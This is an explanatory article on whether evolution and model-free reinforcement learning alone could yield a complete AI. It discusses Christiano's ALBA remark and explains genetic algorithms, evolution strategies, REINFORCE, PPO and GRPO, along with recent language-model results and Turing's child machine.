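# Evolution and model-free reinforcement learning as routes to a complete AI without programmed search or logic

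## The claim and the words it uses

Evolution and model-free reinforcement learning are two ways to get a program to do something without writing down how. People supply a score, a computer tries many versions of the program, and the versions that score well shape the ones that follow. In 2017 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher at UC Berkeley, wrote that people can "definitely make an entire AI out of learning alone", and gave "evolution / model-free RL" as the learning he meant. He called this "the single most likely possibility even though it's not particularly likely".

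He made the remark in a comment on Jessica Taylor's *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017), which assesses his plans for making AI safe, especially a proposal named ALBA. ALBA aims to train a reinforcement learner that stays aligned with the people who oversee it. A human expert trains a weak agent, then works with it, and together they take longer over their decisions to improve them. Those decisions guide the training of a stronger agent, and the cycle repeats.

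Taylor pointed out that ALBA dealt only with systems that work through learning, as Christiano acknowledged. A reader then asked Christiano what a realistic design for a whole AI would look like, given that ALBA left out search, logic and other techniques. His answer began with the remark about learning alone. The alternative was a design that also included any other useful techniques researchers developed. He thought search and planning, one candidate, would fit into ALBA without much trouble. Logic puzzled him more, and the only technique he could readily name for it was to "run your agent for a while".

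Christiano had a practical reason to care which components a complete AI needs. His goal in the slides *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, January 2017) was to produce an aligned version (one that does what its users want) of whatever kind of AI turns out to work, at nearly the same efficiency. That problem differs for each kind of AI. The slides present ALBA as the aligned counterpart of model-free reinforcement learning and list anything beyond that as further work. A working ALBA would therefore cover the whole system only if learning alone is enough for a complete AI. Otherwise, it would cover one component, and somebody would still have to make the others safe.

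### A robot in a maze

Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a maze. Its policy is the program that chooses its next move based on what it has observed so far (a wall ahead, an opening on the left, the turns already made). The policy is usually a neural network, which is a very large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The reward is a number the robot receives for its behaviour, such as 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for running out of battery.

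Reinforcement learning uses those rewards to improve the policy. In model-free reinforcement learning, the robot runs the maze repeatedly, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the moves from successful runs more probable. No separate component predicts where a corridor leads. The robot may come to favour a junction because runs through it tended to end well, without having a map of what lies beyond it. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a map, which the builders supply or the system creates from the robot's own exploration. The system uses the map to predict the result of a left turn before the robot makes it.

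Evolution can work with less information than either. The procedure might make fifty copies of the network, change each copy's weights a little at random, let each copy drive the robot through the maze, and record its total score. It then keeps the best few copies and varies those, or moves the original weights towards the average of the better copies. It needs only one total per copy, not information about which turn won or lost the run.

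Programmed search is a procedure, written by people, that looks through possible future actions while the system runs. At a junction, it would trace "left, left, right" on the map, then "left, right, left" and other sequences, and send the robot along one that ends at the exit. Search needs a model, so it is often used with model-based learning. But model-based learning can also be used without search. Builders might use a learned map only to generate imaginary practice runs, then let the policy drive the robot by itself.

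A logic engine is a hand-written component that derives or checks statements by formal rules. Given the statements "every route to the east gate passes through corridor A" and "corridor A is impassable", it will derive that the east gate is out of reach, without anyone sending the robot to look.

The word "search" is ambiguous here, because training is also a kind of search. Cold Takes' *Supplement to Why AI alignment could be hard*, a blog's primer on the subject, describes machine learning as "searching over computer programs", whereas ordinary programming means writing one. In that sense, evolution and reinforcement learning are entirely search. The same ambiguity comes up in a comment under *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information*, which compares OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, with AlphaZero, DeepMind's player of chess, shogi and Go. Each was produced by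 a hand-designed training algorithm, but AlphaZero also uses tree search, a branching lookahead through moves and replies, when it plays. The commenter wonders whether this is the real difference between them.

Christiano's claim distinguishes learning from programmed search at least largely by what is being searched. He used "learning" to mean a training procedure that searches through possible weights, whereas a hand-written routine that searches through possible moves is something people have added to it.

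### Three readings of "without search or logic"

"Learning alone" evidently excludes search and logic, but it can exclude them from more places or fewer:

1. Nobody programs search or logic into the system. If training happens to produce a network that does either, that is allowed.
2. Neither goes on anywhere, even inside the trained network. The policy reacts to what it observes and never compares one future with another.
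3. The system cannot get at search or logic even as an outside tool, such as a route planner or a proof checker that somebody else wrote.

Suppose the trained network works out where two corridors at a junction would lead before picking one. This is learned planning, in which the network compares future courses of action because training produced that ability. Whether the robot still counts as a product of learning alone depends on whether the phrase rules out only planning that people programmed or all planning. If the robot has instead learned to type queries into a route planner on a terminal in the maze, a ban on outside tools would disqualify it.

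Christiano's wording favours the first item on the list. He wrote of what one can "make an entire AI out of", and contrasted this with a design that would "integrate" further techniques. In the same comment he hoped for safe versions of "each important AI ingredient". These phrases describe what a builder puts into an AI, and they don't limit what the trained network may end up doing.

His other writing suggests that he does not mean to rule out planning inside the network. Arbital's *Learning and logic*, Christiano's essay on logic as a separate ingredient of AI, considers a reinforcement learner that "can form a plan in an environment", and another that argues persuasively for a theorem in order to win a reward. He asks that a dedicated logical reasoner do at least as well on the corresponding logical problems. The comparison would make no sense if he thought reinforcement learners could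 only react. He also writes there that approaches that rely on hand-coded logical rules may be on the wrong side of history, and that he would like algorithms to learn for themselves which approach to inference is most appropriate. The phrase "run your agent for a while" also suggests that the agent does the reasoning and the builder gives it time.

Christiano was answering a question about what a design would include, and he answered in terms of components, which suggests that by "learning alone" he meant a design without search or logic components. Taylor's post, which started the exchange, instead describes search and logic as "hard-to-learn forms of cognition", which makes them kinds of thinking rather than parts added to a design. If Christiano had adopted that usage, "learning alone" might have meant an AI that does no such thinking. Taylor's doubt that learning can account for reasoning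 at all is a separate objection that stands on either reading.

His words are less clear about outside tools. An "entire" AI sounds like one that needs no help, but the Arbital essay mentions in passing that a system might learn that a calculator is a useful guide to arithmetic, which treats the tool as one more object in the world to learn about. A sensible test is who made the connection. If the robot learned through its rewards that visiting the terminal is useful, then the route planner counts as part of the maze. If engineers send every decision through the route planner, they have programmed search in. There will be cases in between, and a robot that had learned to visit the terminal before every turn would technically satisfy the claim but wouldn't be very interesting evidence for it.

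From here on, "without search or logic" means that nobody programmed either of them into the system.

### Most likely and still unlikely

The remark contains two claims. The first is that one can "definitely" make an AI this way, which is a claim about possibility, with no limit on computing power or years. The second is that this is the most likely way, which is a forecast about what people will do. Somebody could accept the first and still expect that nobody will ever take this route, because an easier one will produce an AI sooner.

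The forecast can sound like a contradiction, since Christiano puts learning alone ahead of everything else and then says that it probably won't happen. It is only the ordinary situation of a favourite in a crowded race. The figures below are invented for illustration and are not Christiano's:

| Route to a complete AI | Invented chance |
|---|---|
| Learning alone | 30% |
| Learning plus programmed search | 25% |
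| Learning plus a logic engine or some other known technique | 25% |
| Something nobody has thought of yet | 20% |

Learning alone is the most likely of the four ways the first complete AI could come about, but there is a 70 percent chance that one of the other three produces it instead. That outcome alone would therefore do little to refute the forecast, though accumulating evidence could still change the probabilities.

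Which route comes first also depends on how one groups them. If the two middle rows are merged into "learning plus something that people programmed", that route has 50 percent, well ahead of learning alone, even though the underlying estimates are the same. If the top row is instead split into model-free reinforcement learning, with 24 points, and evolution, with 6, neither leads any more. Christiano did not list the alternatives he had in mind, so "single most likely" is less informative than it seems. It is safer to conclude that he gave learning alone a substantial chance, but less than one half.

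He took rivals seriously. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which he posted in October 2017, considers what would follow if powerful AI systems resembled AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that combined a learned network with tree search to play Go. He thought this would be lucky, because work on aligning such a design could begin at once. The design would fall in the second row of the invented table.

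Christiano's own closest estimate is older and covers a broader category. In November 2016 he put the chance of people building "prosaic AGI" at more than 10 percent. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a human being's. By "prosaic" he meant an AGI that can replicate human behaviour but involves no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. It would use known methods with much more computing power and a lot of adjustment. He expected that a superhuman system of this kind would most likely come from reinforcement learning, because he thought other frameworks would need new ideas to get past the human level.

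Prosaic AGI is a wider category than learning alone because it also includes old techniques that are not learning. Tree search, for example, was decades old in 2016, and a system that used it could still count as prosaic AGI. The figure for prosaic AGI is therefore not an estimate for the narrower route. It is also only a lower bound, and a lower bound on the whole category sets neither a lower nor an upper bound on one part of it.

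### Whether evolution counts as learning

The invented split between evolution and reinforcement learning bears on a disagreement between Christiano and Taylor. Christiano's remark joins evolution and reinforcement learning with a slash and treats them as one route. Taylor had placed at least one form of evolution outside the kind of learning that ALBA could handle. Her post lists reasons people might expect an AI to be powerful without explaining its power as learning. For example, its design might closely follow the human brain, or natural selection might produce it inside one big world that would be hard to divide up without making the process less efficient.

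The maze shows why the splitting matters. When fifty copies of the network each drive through the same empty maze, every run is a separate trial. Any run could be repeated, or all fifty run on different computers, and the scores would still be comparable. Taylor allows that separate worlds like these might be treated as "different hypotheses", which brings the process close to ordinary learning. If all the robots instead share one enormous maze, where they block each other's corridors, compete for the charging points and build copies of themselves, how well a robot does depends on which others are there and on everything that happened earlier. Running one robot again by itself would not give the same result. There is also no score, since some robots simply leave copies behind and others don't. ALBA works by replacing the reward with an overseer's judgement, so it needs a reward that this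 process doesn't have.

Christiano agreed in his reply that learning is not the only thing that drives AI, but said that it "appears to be the 'hard part'" of analysing procedures like evolution, and that he got stuck there when he tried. Taylor recalled from an earlier conversation that he thought one might be able to break evolution down into selection and deliberation, and that this might be enough to produce an aligned version. In March 2017 Christiano had already written that his general strategy for model-free reinforcement learning also applied to techniques like evolution. These remarks express a hope that the case of the single large world can be broken down into familiar parts, but they do not fully answer it.

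But the disagreement is about what ALBA could make safe. It matters much less to what people could build, because natural selection in one vast maze also involves no programmed search or logic engine, and if it ever produced a complete AI, Christiano's "definitely" would be right. Engineers almost always run the other sort of evolution, in which someone writes a scoring rule and the copies are tested separately. Grouping that sort with reinforcement learning is easy to defend, because both methods change a policy's weights in response to a score for how well the policy did.

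## How evolution and model-free reinforcement learning work

If a robot scores 0.3 in a maze, the score doesn't show which of its network's weights to raise and which to lower. Evolution and model-free reinforcement learning both work this out by trying random variations. The main difference is that evolution varies the weights, while reinforcement learning usually varies the actions.

### Genetic algorithms

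A genetic algorithm is the simplest form of evolution. With the fifty networks in the maze, it might keep the ten that scored best, delete the other forty, refill the population with slightly altered copies of the ten, and repeat. Some versions also combine two parents, so that a new network gets some of its weights from each. The algorithm selects networks by their scores, without analyzing why they did well. Most of the random changes do harm, but the algorithm copies the networks with the few helpful ones, so small improvements build up over the generations.

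In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Stanley, Clune and colleagues used a simple genetic algorithm to evolve networks with over four million weights, the largest anyone had evolved by a traditional method. The networks did well at Atari games and at making a simulated humanoid walk. The team also tried novelty search, which favours networks that behave differently from earlier ones. This helps when the score is deceptive. For example, if the maze robot is scored on how close it is to the exit in a straight line, selection may fill the population with robots parked in a dead end just behind the exit wall, where a robot has to move away from the exit to get out.

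### Evolution strategies

A genetic algorithm makes no further use of the forty networks it deletes, even though their scores are informative. If a change made the robot worse, the opposite change might make it better. An evolution strategy can use all fifty scores. It keeps one central set of weights, θ, and uses the population to estimate which way to move it.

In each round the computer draws n lists of random numbers, ε₁ to εₙ, with one number for every weight. The numbers come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The computer multiplies each list by a small noise size σ, adds it to θ, runs the resulting policy and records its score F. The estimate is the average of score times perturbation, divided by the noise size:

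g = (1/σ) × average of (Fᵢ × εᵢ)

The centre then moves a small step along g, and the next round starts from there.

If the robot does better whenever a particular weight goes up, the lists with a positive number in that place will tend to have higher scores, so the average will be positive there. For a weight that makes no difference, high scores go with positive and negative numbers equally often, so the average is close to zero. Dividing by σ turns a difference in score into a slope, the score gained per unit of weight. The list of slopes for all the weights is the gradient.

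Strictly speaking, g estimates the gradient of a blurred score, the average score of a cloud of policies around θ. Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI, whose version of the method later researchers built on, explain in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the blur makes it possible to train on scores that jump. A score for reaching the exit may be 0 for one setting of the weights and 1 for the next, with no slope anywhere, but the share of nearby policies that reach the exit changes smoothly.

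The team tested every perturbation together with its mirror image, −ε, to reduce the effect of luck. They replaced raw scores with ranks so that one outlier couldn't dominate a round. Their computers generated the random numbers from shared seeds, so each machine could rebuild the others' perturbations and had to send out only a single number, its score.

### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods, a large family within model-free reinforcement learning, put the noise in the actions. The network gives every possible action a probability, the computer draws one action accordingly, and the weights stay fixed for the whole run. The basic rule is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. After a run with total reward R, it estimates the gradient as

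g = R × sum over all steps of ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action a it took after observing s. ∇ is the list of slopes, so ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make the same action more likely next time. The learner has no formula for the maze, so it cannot calculate how the reward depends on the weights. But the policy is a formula, and backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how a network's output depends on each weight, gives the slopes of log π exactly. REINFORCE multiplies these slopes by a reward that the learner only has to observe.

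When a run ends at the exit, REINFORCE makes all of its actions more likely, including pointless detours. Working out which actions contributed to the success is called the credit assignment problem, and REINFORCE handles it by averaging over many runs. If a detour makes no difference to success, runs without it succeed just as often, and over enough runs their updates cancel the ones that favored the detour.

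Averaging is slow when all the rewards are large. Suppose every run earns either 100 or 101. Each run then strongly raises the probability of the actions it contained, and the useful information is the small difference between these large updates. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 from each reward leaves +0.5 or −0.5, which is called the advantage. This doesn't change the average estimate as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action chosen. Because the action probabilities add up to 1, raising one lowers others, so the slopes of log π average to zero and still do when multiplied by a constant.

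An actor-critic method adds a second network, the critic, which learns to predict how much more reward will follow from the present situation. Its forecast serves as the baseline and can also help assign credit to individual actions. If the forecast rises from 0.2 before a left turn to 0.6 after it, training can credit the turn with 0.4 at once, whatever happens later in the run. This introduces bias, because a wrong forecast gives wrong credit. The method is still model-free because the critic predicts reward, not the next corridor.

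Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, is designed for taking several training steps from the same batch of runs. Reusing a batch saves computation, but after the first step the batch comes from an outdated policy. PPO calculates the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its old one, then maximises the smaller of ρ × A and clip(ρ) × A, where A is the advantage and the clip keeps ρ between, say, 0.8 and 1.2. If a good action had a probability of 0.5, raising that to 0.6 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing, which discourages large steps. PPO normally uses a critic.

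Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and the company later used for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, keeps PPO's clipping but drops the critic. The language model answers the same question several times, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus that mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a right answer gets +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for GRPO in which every token of an answer (a word or piece of a word) gets the same advantage,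 so credit assignment within an answer is about as crude as in REINFORCE. *ESSAM* (2026) proposes an evolution strategy as a rival, but still describes PPO and GRPO as the mainstream choices for reinforcement learning on language models.

Temporal-difference learning learns from the difference between successive predictions. The critic in the left-turn example uses it, and so does Q-learning, which doesn't need a separate policy network. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and acting well from then on. After a step that yields reward r and leads to situation s′, it changes Q(s, a) by α × [r + γ × (the highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a)], where α is the learning rate and γ is either 1 or slightly lower, to make later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot's estimate for a left turn is 0.4, and the turn brings no reward but leads to a junction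 where the best estimate is 0.9. With α at 0.5 and γ at 1, the estimate for the left turn rises to 0.65. Over many runs, the value of the exit spreads backwards through the maze, one junction at a time. The robot mostly takes the action with the highest Q but occasionally tries a random one. It has no map, because Q(s, a) stores only the expected reward and not which junction comes next.

### One choice worked both ways

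In a simple example, a policy chooses once between A and B. Its single weight θ is a logit, which the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) converts into the probability of choosing A. At θ = 0, p = 0.5. Choosing A scores 1 and choosing B scores 0, so the expected score equals p. Its true slope with respect to θ is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at θ = 0.

For the policy gradient, the slope of log π is 1 − p = 0.5 when the policy chooses A and −p = −0.5 when it chooses B. Half of the plays choose A and contribute 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the other half choose B and contribute 0 × (−0.5) = 0, so the average is 0.25.

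In this example, the evolution strategy uses σ = 0.1 and the mirrored perturbations ε = +1 and ε = −1. The policy chooses A with probability 0.525 when θ = 0.1 and 0.475 when θ = −0.1. Multiplying each expected score by its ε and averaging gives (0.525 − 0.475)/2 = 0.025. Dividing by σ gives 0.25 again, or 0.2498 with more decimals. With a learning rate of 1, either method moves θ to 0.25 and the probability of A to 0.56.

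These are averages, and estimates from single plays can be very different. One play of plain REINFORCE gives an estimate of either 0.5 or 0. With a baseline of 0.5, choosing A gives 0.5 × 0.5 and choosing B gives (−0.5) × (−0.5), so every play gives exactly 0.25, though this lack of variation is peculiar to this example. The evolution strategy's estimates vary far more if each perturbed policy plays only once and scores 0 or 1. A mirrored pair then gives an estimate of 5, 0 or −5. The average is still about 0.25, but it takes roughly 200 pairs to make it as steady as one play of plain REINFORCE. A larger σ reduces the variation. At σ = 1 a pair gives 0.5, 0 or −0.5, but the average falls to 0.23 because the estimate now averages over policies where the curve is flatter.

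### Noise in the actions or in the weights

Policy gradients perform close to their best when a single weight governs a single decision. Salimans and colleagues showed that in longer runs, the variance of a policy-gradient estimate is roughly the variance of the reward times the variance of the summed slopes. That sum has one term per step, so estimates from 1,000-step runs have about ten times the variance of estimates from 100-step runs, and need about ten times as many runs for the same precision. An evolution strategy draws its noise once, at the start of the run, so the second factor does not depend on the run's length. They checked this on the Atari game Pong by letting the policy act once every one, two, three or four frames, and the learning curves looked similar.

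To cope with long runs, policy-gradient methods can discount later rewards, so that each action gets credit for rewards over a shorter stretch, or use a critic, which estimates value. Both bias the gradient estimate if an early action has effects much later. Salimans and colleagues conclude that evolution strategies are attractive when runs are long, actions have lasting effects and there is no good value estimate.

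Evolution can need more steps to train a model with more weights, because each random perturbation changes every weight at once and produces only one score for all the changes. In general non-smooth problems, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of weights. But the difficulty depends on how many independent directions affect the score, which may be far fewer. Salimans and colleagues give the example of duplicating every input and its weight in a linear model. This doubles the number of weights, but the problem is no harder once the noise and the learning rate are halved. In their Atari experiments, larger networks did slightly better than smaller ones.

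Where the noise is added also changes how the policy explores. A robot with noise in its actions may turn left and then right at random. With noise in its weights, the robot follows a slightly altered rule for the whole run, which might keep it close to the left-hand wall. Salimans and colleagues trained humanoids this way and saw them learn to walk sideways and backwards. They never saw these gaits with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that preceded PPO.

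Neither family needs a differentiable score, meaning one whose slopes can be calculated. Policy gradients do need a network whose action probabilities are differentiable, because backpropagation has to pass through it, but evolution strategies don't. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a language model made entirely of 8-bit whole numbers. They also propose using evolution to train networks joined to symbolic modules for memory or calculation. Evolution is therefore as usable for a hybrid with a hand-written logic engine as for learning alone, so progress in evolution isn't automatically evidence for Christiano's route.

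Neither evolution nor model-free reinforcement learning needs a separate score for each step. An evolution strategy uses only the total score. REINFORCE can do the same, while a critic or Q-learning benefits from rewards that arrive along the way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution because its score depends on two separate answers, one to a question and one about whether the model knows the answer. Ordinary backpropagation treats the two as unrelated examples. A policy gradient could also use this score by treating both answers as a single run, so evolution is more convenient than necessary here.

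Salimans and colleagues estimate that leaving out backpropagation reduces the computation per run by about two thirds and can reduce memory use even more. The memory saving was a modest advantage in 2017 but became a large one for language models, where memory often limits training.

### From walking robots to language models

Salimans and colleagues tested their evolutionary method on simulated robots controlled by small networks (two layers of 64 units). Depending on the task, it needed between 0.3 and 7.9 times as much experience as TRPO to match the performance TRPO reached after five million steps. The harder tasks, hopping and walking, needed the most experience. They also compared the method with A3C, an actor-critic method, on 51 Atari games, using about the same amount of computation for each. Evolution did better in 23 games and worse in 28, and it used about three times as many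 frames of play. Its main advantage was speed when run on many processors. Training a humanoid to walk took 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. They found the method brittle until they changed how some of the networks were built.

For years almost nobody tried evolution strategies on networks with billions of weights, because searching so many dimensions at random looked hopeless. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied them to seven pretrained language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, perturbing every weight and using a population of only 30. The task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3.

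The evolution strategy beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models. It improved the models' scores by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. The contrast was starkest for the smallest model, which went from 0.1 to 14.4 percent with evolution and to at most 0.5 percent with reinforcement learning. All methods used the same number of training evaluations. The team tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model but used the same evolution settings for all of them.

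Sarkar and colleagues used large populations instead. This is hard on a graphics processor (GPU) because, if every member has its own complete set of perturbed weights, the GPU mostly moves weights around and does very little calculating. Their method, EGGROLL, builds each perturbation from two thin matrices. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, an ordinary perturbation has about 16.8 million random numbers. With the thinnest matrices, a single column and a single row, EGGROLL needs only 8,192, and each entry of the grid is the product of one number from the column and one from the row. The GPU can then do the main multiplication once for all members together and add a small correction for each.

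This ran at up to 91 percent of the speed of using the model without training it, about a hundred times faster than the ordinary method for billion-weight models with large populations. Each perturbation is very restricted, but the update sums a great many of them, so it can move the weights in any direction. The loss of precision seems small. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that the version that needs the least computation adds only 0.098 percent to the variance at a width of 4,096, assuming the score is locally close to linear.

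Most of Sarkar and colleagues' tests used RWKV, a recurrent language model that needs little memory per running copy, which suits large populations. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, with the same GPU and the same time, EGGROLL reached 35 percent on Countdown and GRPO reached 23 percent. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. On a model with 7 billion weights, it also beat GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On a model with 14 billion weights, it raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, from 13 to 30 percent in 12 hours on 32 GPUs. GRPO needed too much memory to be compared at that size. On Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, the two methods performed about equally, so part of EGGROLL's advantage on RWKV may come from the choice of model.

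### What happened when others repeated it

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared Qiu and colleagues' code with a different implementation of GRPO, using two small models and four tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four points. The gap was much larger on Countdown with a Llama model of one billion weights, where evolution reached 15.2 percent and GRPO 37.6 percent.

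In the 2025 paper, evolution scored 16.8 percent with the same model and task, and GRPO's best score was 14.5 percent. Evolution scored nearly the same in both studies, but GRPO scored more than twice as high in the second. With the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, both methods scored higher in the second study, but GRPO improved much more, from 14.8 to 56.4 percent. The evaluations may differ in other ways too, but the most likely explanation is that evolution works about as well as Qiu and colleagues reported and that their GRPO baseline was weak.

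Later comparisons found smaller differences between the two methods. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on four tasks. After 300 rounds, evolution was ahead on all four, scoring 78.6 percent against 74.5 on Countdown. Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation on four models. GRPO had the better average when the model got one attempt per question, and evolution did when it got 32 attempts and only one had to be correct. With a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, evolution slightly lowered single-attempt accuracy, from 60.1 percent to 59.6.

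Ba and colleagues attribute the difference to the way GRPO concentrates probability on answers that already succeed. This improves the typical answer but makes rare alternatives even less likely, while evolution kept more of the variety. The gaps are only a few points in either direction, and training with one method and then the other gave useful compromises.

How can thirty random perturbations steer four billion weights? Hoy and colleagues' answer is that they hardly steer them at all. By their formula for a locally linear score, less than one part in 100 million of the squared length of each step points along the gradient. Almost everything else is a random walk in directions that make no difference to the task. For such a walk they derive the squared distance from the starting weights as

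α² × T × d / N

where α is the step size, T the number of rounds, d the number of weights and N the population. Their settings (0.00075, 100 rounds, about 4 billion weights, a population of 30) give a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.3. GRPO had moved the weights by 1.0. The walk does no harm to the task as long as most directions really are flat. This may also explain why larger pretrained models don't need larger populations. Ba and colleagues found that cutting the population from 64 to 16 cost a half-billion-weight model 3.5 points of training reward, and a 3-billion-weight model only 0.3.

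Weight changes that barely affect performance on one task may affect it on another, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Abdi and colleagues kept training on Countdown with evolution long after progress there had stopped, and saw accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense fall by about 10 percent. GRPO caused no such loss. Hoy and colleagues found that general knowledge scores fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent after training on four tasks in a row, though the ability to follow instructions improved. Ba and colleagues found that abilities on other tasks stayed mostly intact despite weight changes more than 40 times as large as GRPO's, and they attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set. Both studies that found losses trained on 200 examples per task, which is consistent with this explanation, but none of the three studies tested it by varying the amount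 of data.

Ba and colleagues got no benefit from mirrored perturbations on GSM8K, where a model writes a new answer each time and the randomness in the two answers no longer cancels out. Kaya and Hashemi improved EGGROLL by dropping the mirrored run. Given equal time, their version did better than the original in eleven of fourteen settings, with models of up to 14 billion weights, and was never significantly worse.

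All these language models had learned from huge amounts of human text before evolution began. The experiments therefore show that evolution can adjust a capable network, but not whether it can produce one. Sarkar and colleagues did train one language model from random weights, the small one made of whole numbers. With a population of 1,048,576, it predicted text somewhat better than a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better). However, the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent rather than the stronger optimisers people normally use. The evolved model also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and it was scored on predicting human text, not on acting in a world.

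## The argument that a score could be enough

Nobody has yet produced a broadly capable AI from random weights and a score alone, so Christiano's "definitely" has to rest on an argument. He did not spell the argument out, but it needs three premises, and the forecast that people will take this route needs a fourth:

1. Capacity: a large enough network with memory can represent programs that plan, reason and learn.
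2. Environment: a rich enough environment rewards those abilities.
3. Cost: training can find such programs at an affordable cost.
4. Competition: no design that mixes learning with programmed search, logic or other components gets there first.

### What each premise needs

Capacity is the easiest to establish. A unit in a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and can switch on when the total passes a threshold. A unit with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 switches on only when both inputs are on, which makes it an AND gate. A unit with one such input, a weight of −1 and a threshold of −0.5 switches on only when the input is off, which makes it a NOT gate. Engineers can build all of a computer's logic from these two gates, plus a memory that carries results from one step to the next. A large enough network with memory could therefore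 run a tree search or a proof checker if its weights had the right values, though this doesn't show that training would find those values.

Whether the environment premise holds depends on the task. If the maze never changes, the robot can get a perfect score by following a fixed list of turns, and planning would not improve it. If the walls move between runs, it helps to remember the dead ends already met in the current run. If the battery is too small to allow wrong turns, it helps to work out a route before moving. The benefits of these abilities must also outweigh their drawbacks. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that cleverer animals may need more energy and mature more slowly, and that in a very deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning.

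The premise about how many tries learning takes is harder to judge, because a small change in the reward can greatly change that number. Suppose the maze has twenty junctions with two exits each, and the robot earns a reward only if it gets all twenty right. A robot that turns at random will succeed about once in a million runs. If it also earns a little at each correct turn, it can learn one junction at a time, in a few dozen tries. The right policy is the same under both rewards, but finding it takes thousands of times as many tries under the first.

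Competition matters only to the forecast, because the claim that a score can be enough would still be true if a hybrid that needed less computing came first. If "can" means possible with unlimited computing power, the argument doesn't need its premise about computing requirements either, and the claim becomes nearly trivial. A network with a million 8-bit weights has a finite number of possible settings (the number has about 2.4 million digits), and a procedure that keeps changing the weights at random will eventually try them all. It then needs only a score that identifies the right one. The main question is therefore whether the amount of computing required is feasible.

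### Evolution as an existence proof

The usual evidence that a score can be enough is human evolution. Some organisms left more descendants than others, and after a few billion years this had produced brains that plan journeys, prove theorems and learn languages. Natural selection did this without a programmed planner or logic engine.

This supports the capacity premise, provided that a computer can imitate the relevant functions of neurons. It also shows that at least one environment rewarded these abilities enough to produce them. It gives much weaker support to the premise about how much computing is needed, since evolution operated across a whole planet, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating its work by straightforward simulation would take far more computing power than another century of Moore's law could supply. It does not support the competition premise, because natural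 selection was not competing with engineers. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that engineers will write the learning algorithm themselves, without using evolution.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments that people have drawn from the human example. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that computers will become fast enough to run an artificial evolution with comparable results. The more general argument from problem difficulty is that if a blind process could produce intelligence, the problem cannot be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it before long by some method. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible before people managed it.

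The argument from problem difficulty is encouraging for AI in general, but engineers can reach the same result as evolution by a different method, as they did with aeroplanes, which don't flap their wings. The argument therefore favours a hybrid with tree search at least as much as it favours learning alone. Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms supports Christiano's route in particular, and it is the one Shulman and Bostrom doubt, because of the computing power it requires.

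### Turing's child machine

The parallel between evolution and building an AI is about as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers might write the program of an adult mind in fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded. He wanted a faster way, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, which would make the program easy to write.

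Turing did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. An experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, and try another. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes between machines to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He thought this would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who can see why a machine fails can often think of a change that will help.

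Turing's proposal is less pure than Christiano's, because someone who diagnoses faults and chooses the changes is doing part of the design. Turing was also open to building a complete system of logical inference into the child machine, which is a logic engine in the sense used here. He had taught a simple reward-and-punishment machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

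Turing thought that rewards and punishments could be at best a part of teaching. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. His example is a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and is hit for every wrong guess. Picking one sentence out of a million possibilities takes at least about twenty yes-or-no answers, and the poem has many sentences. Turing therefore wanted to give the machine orders in some language as well.

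### What human existence can show

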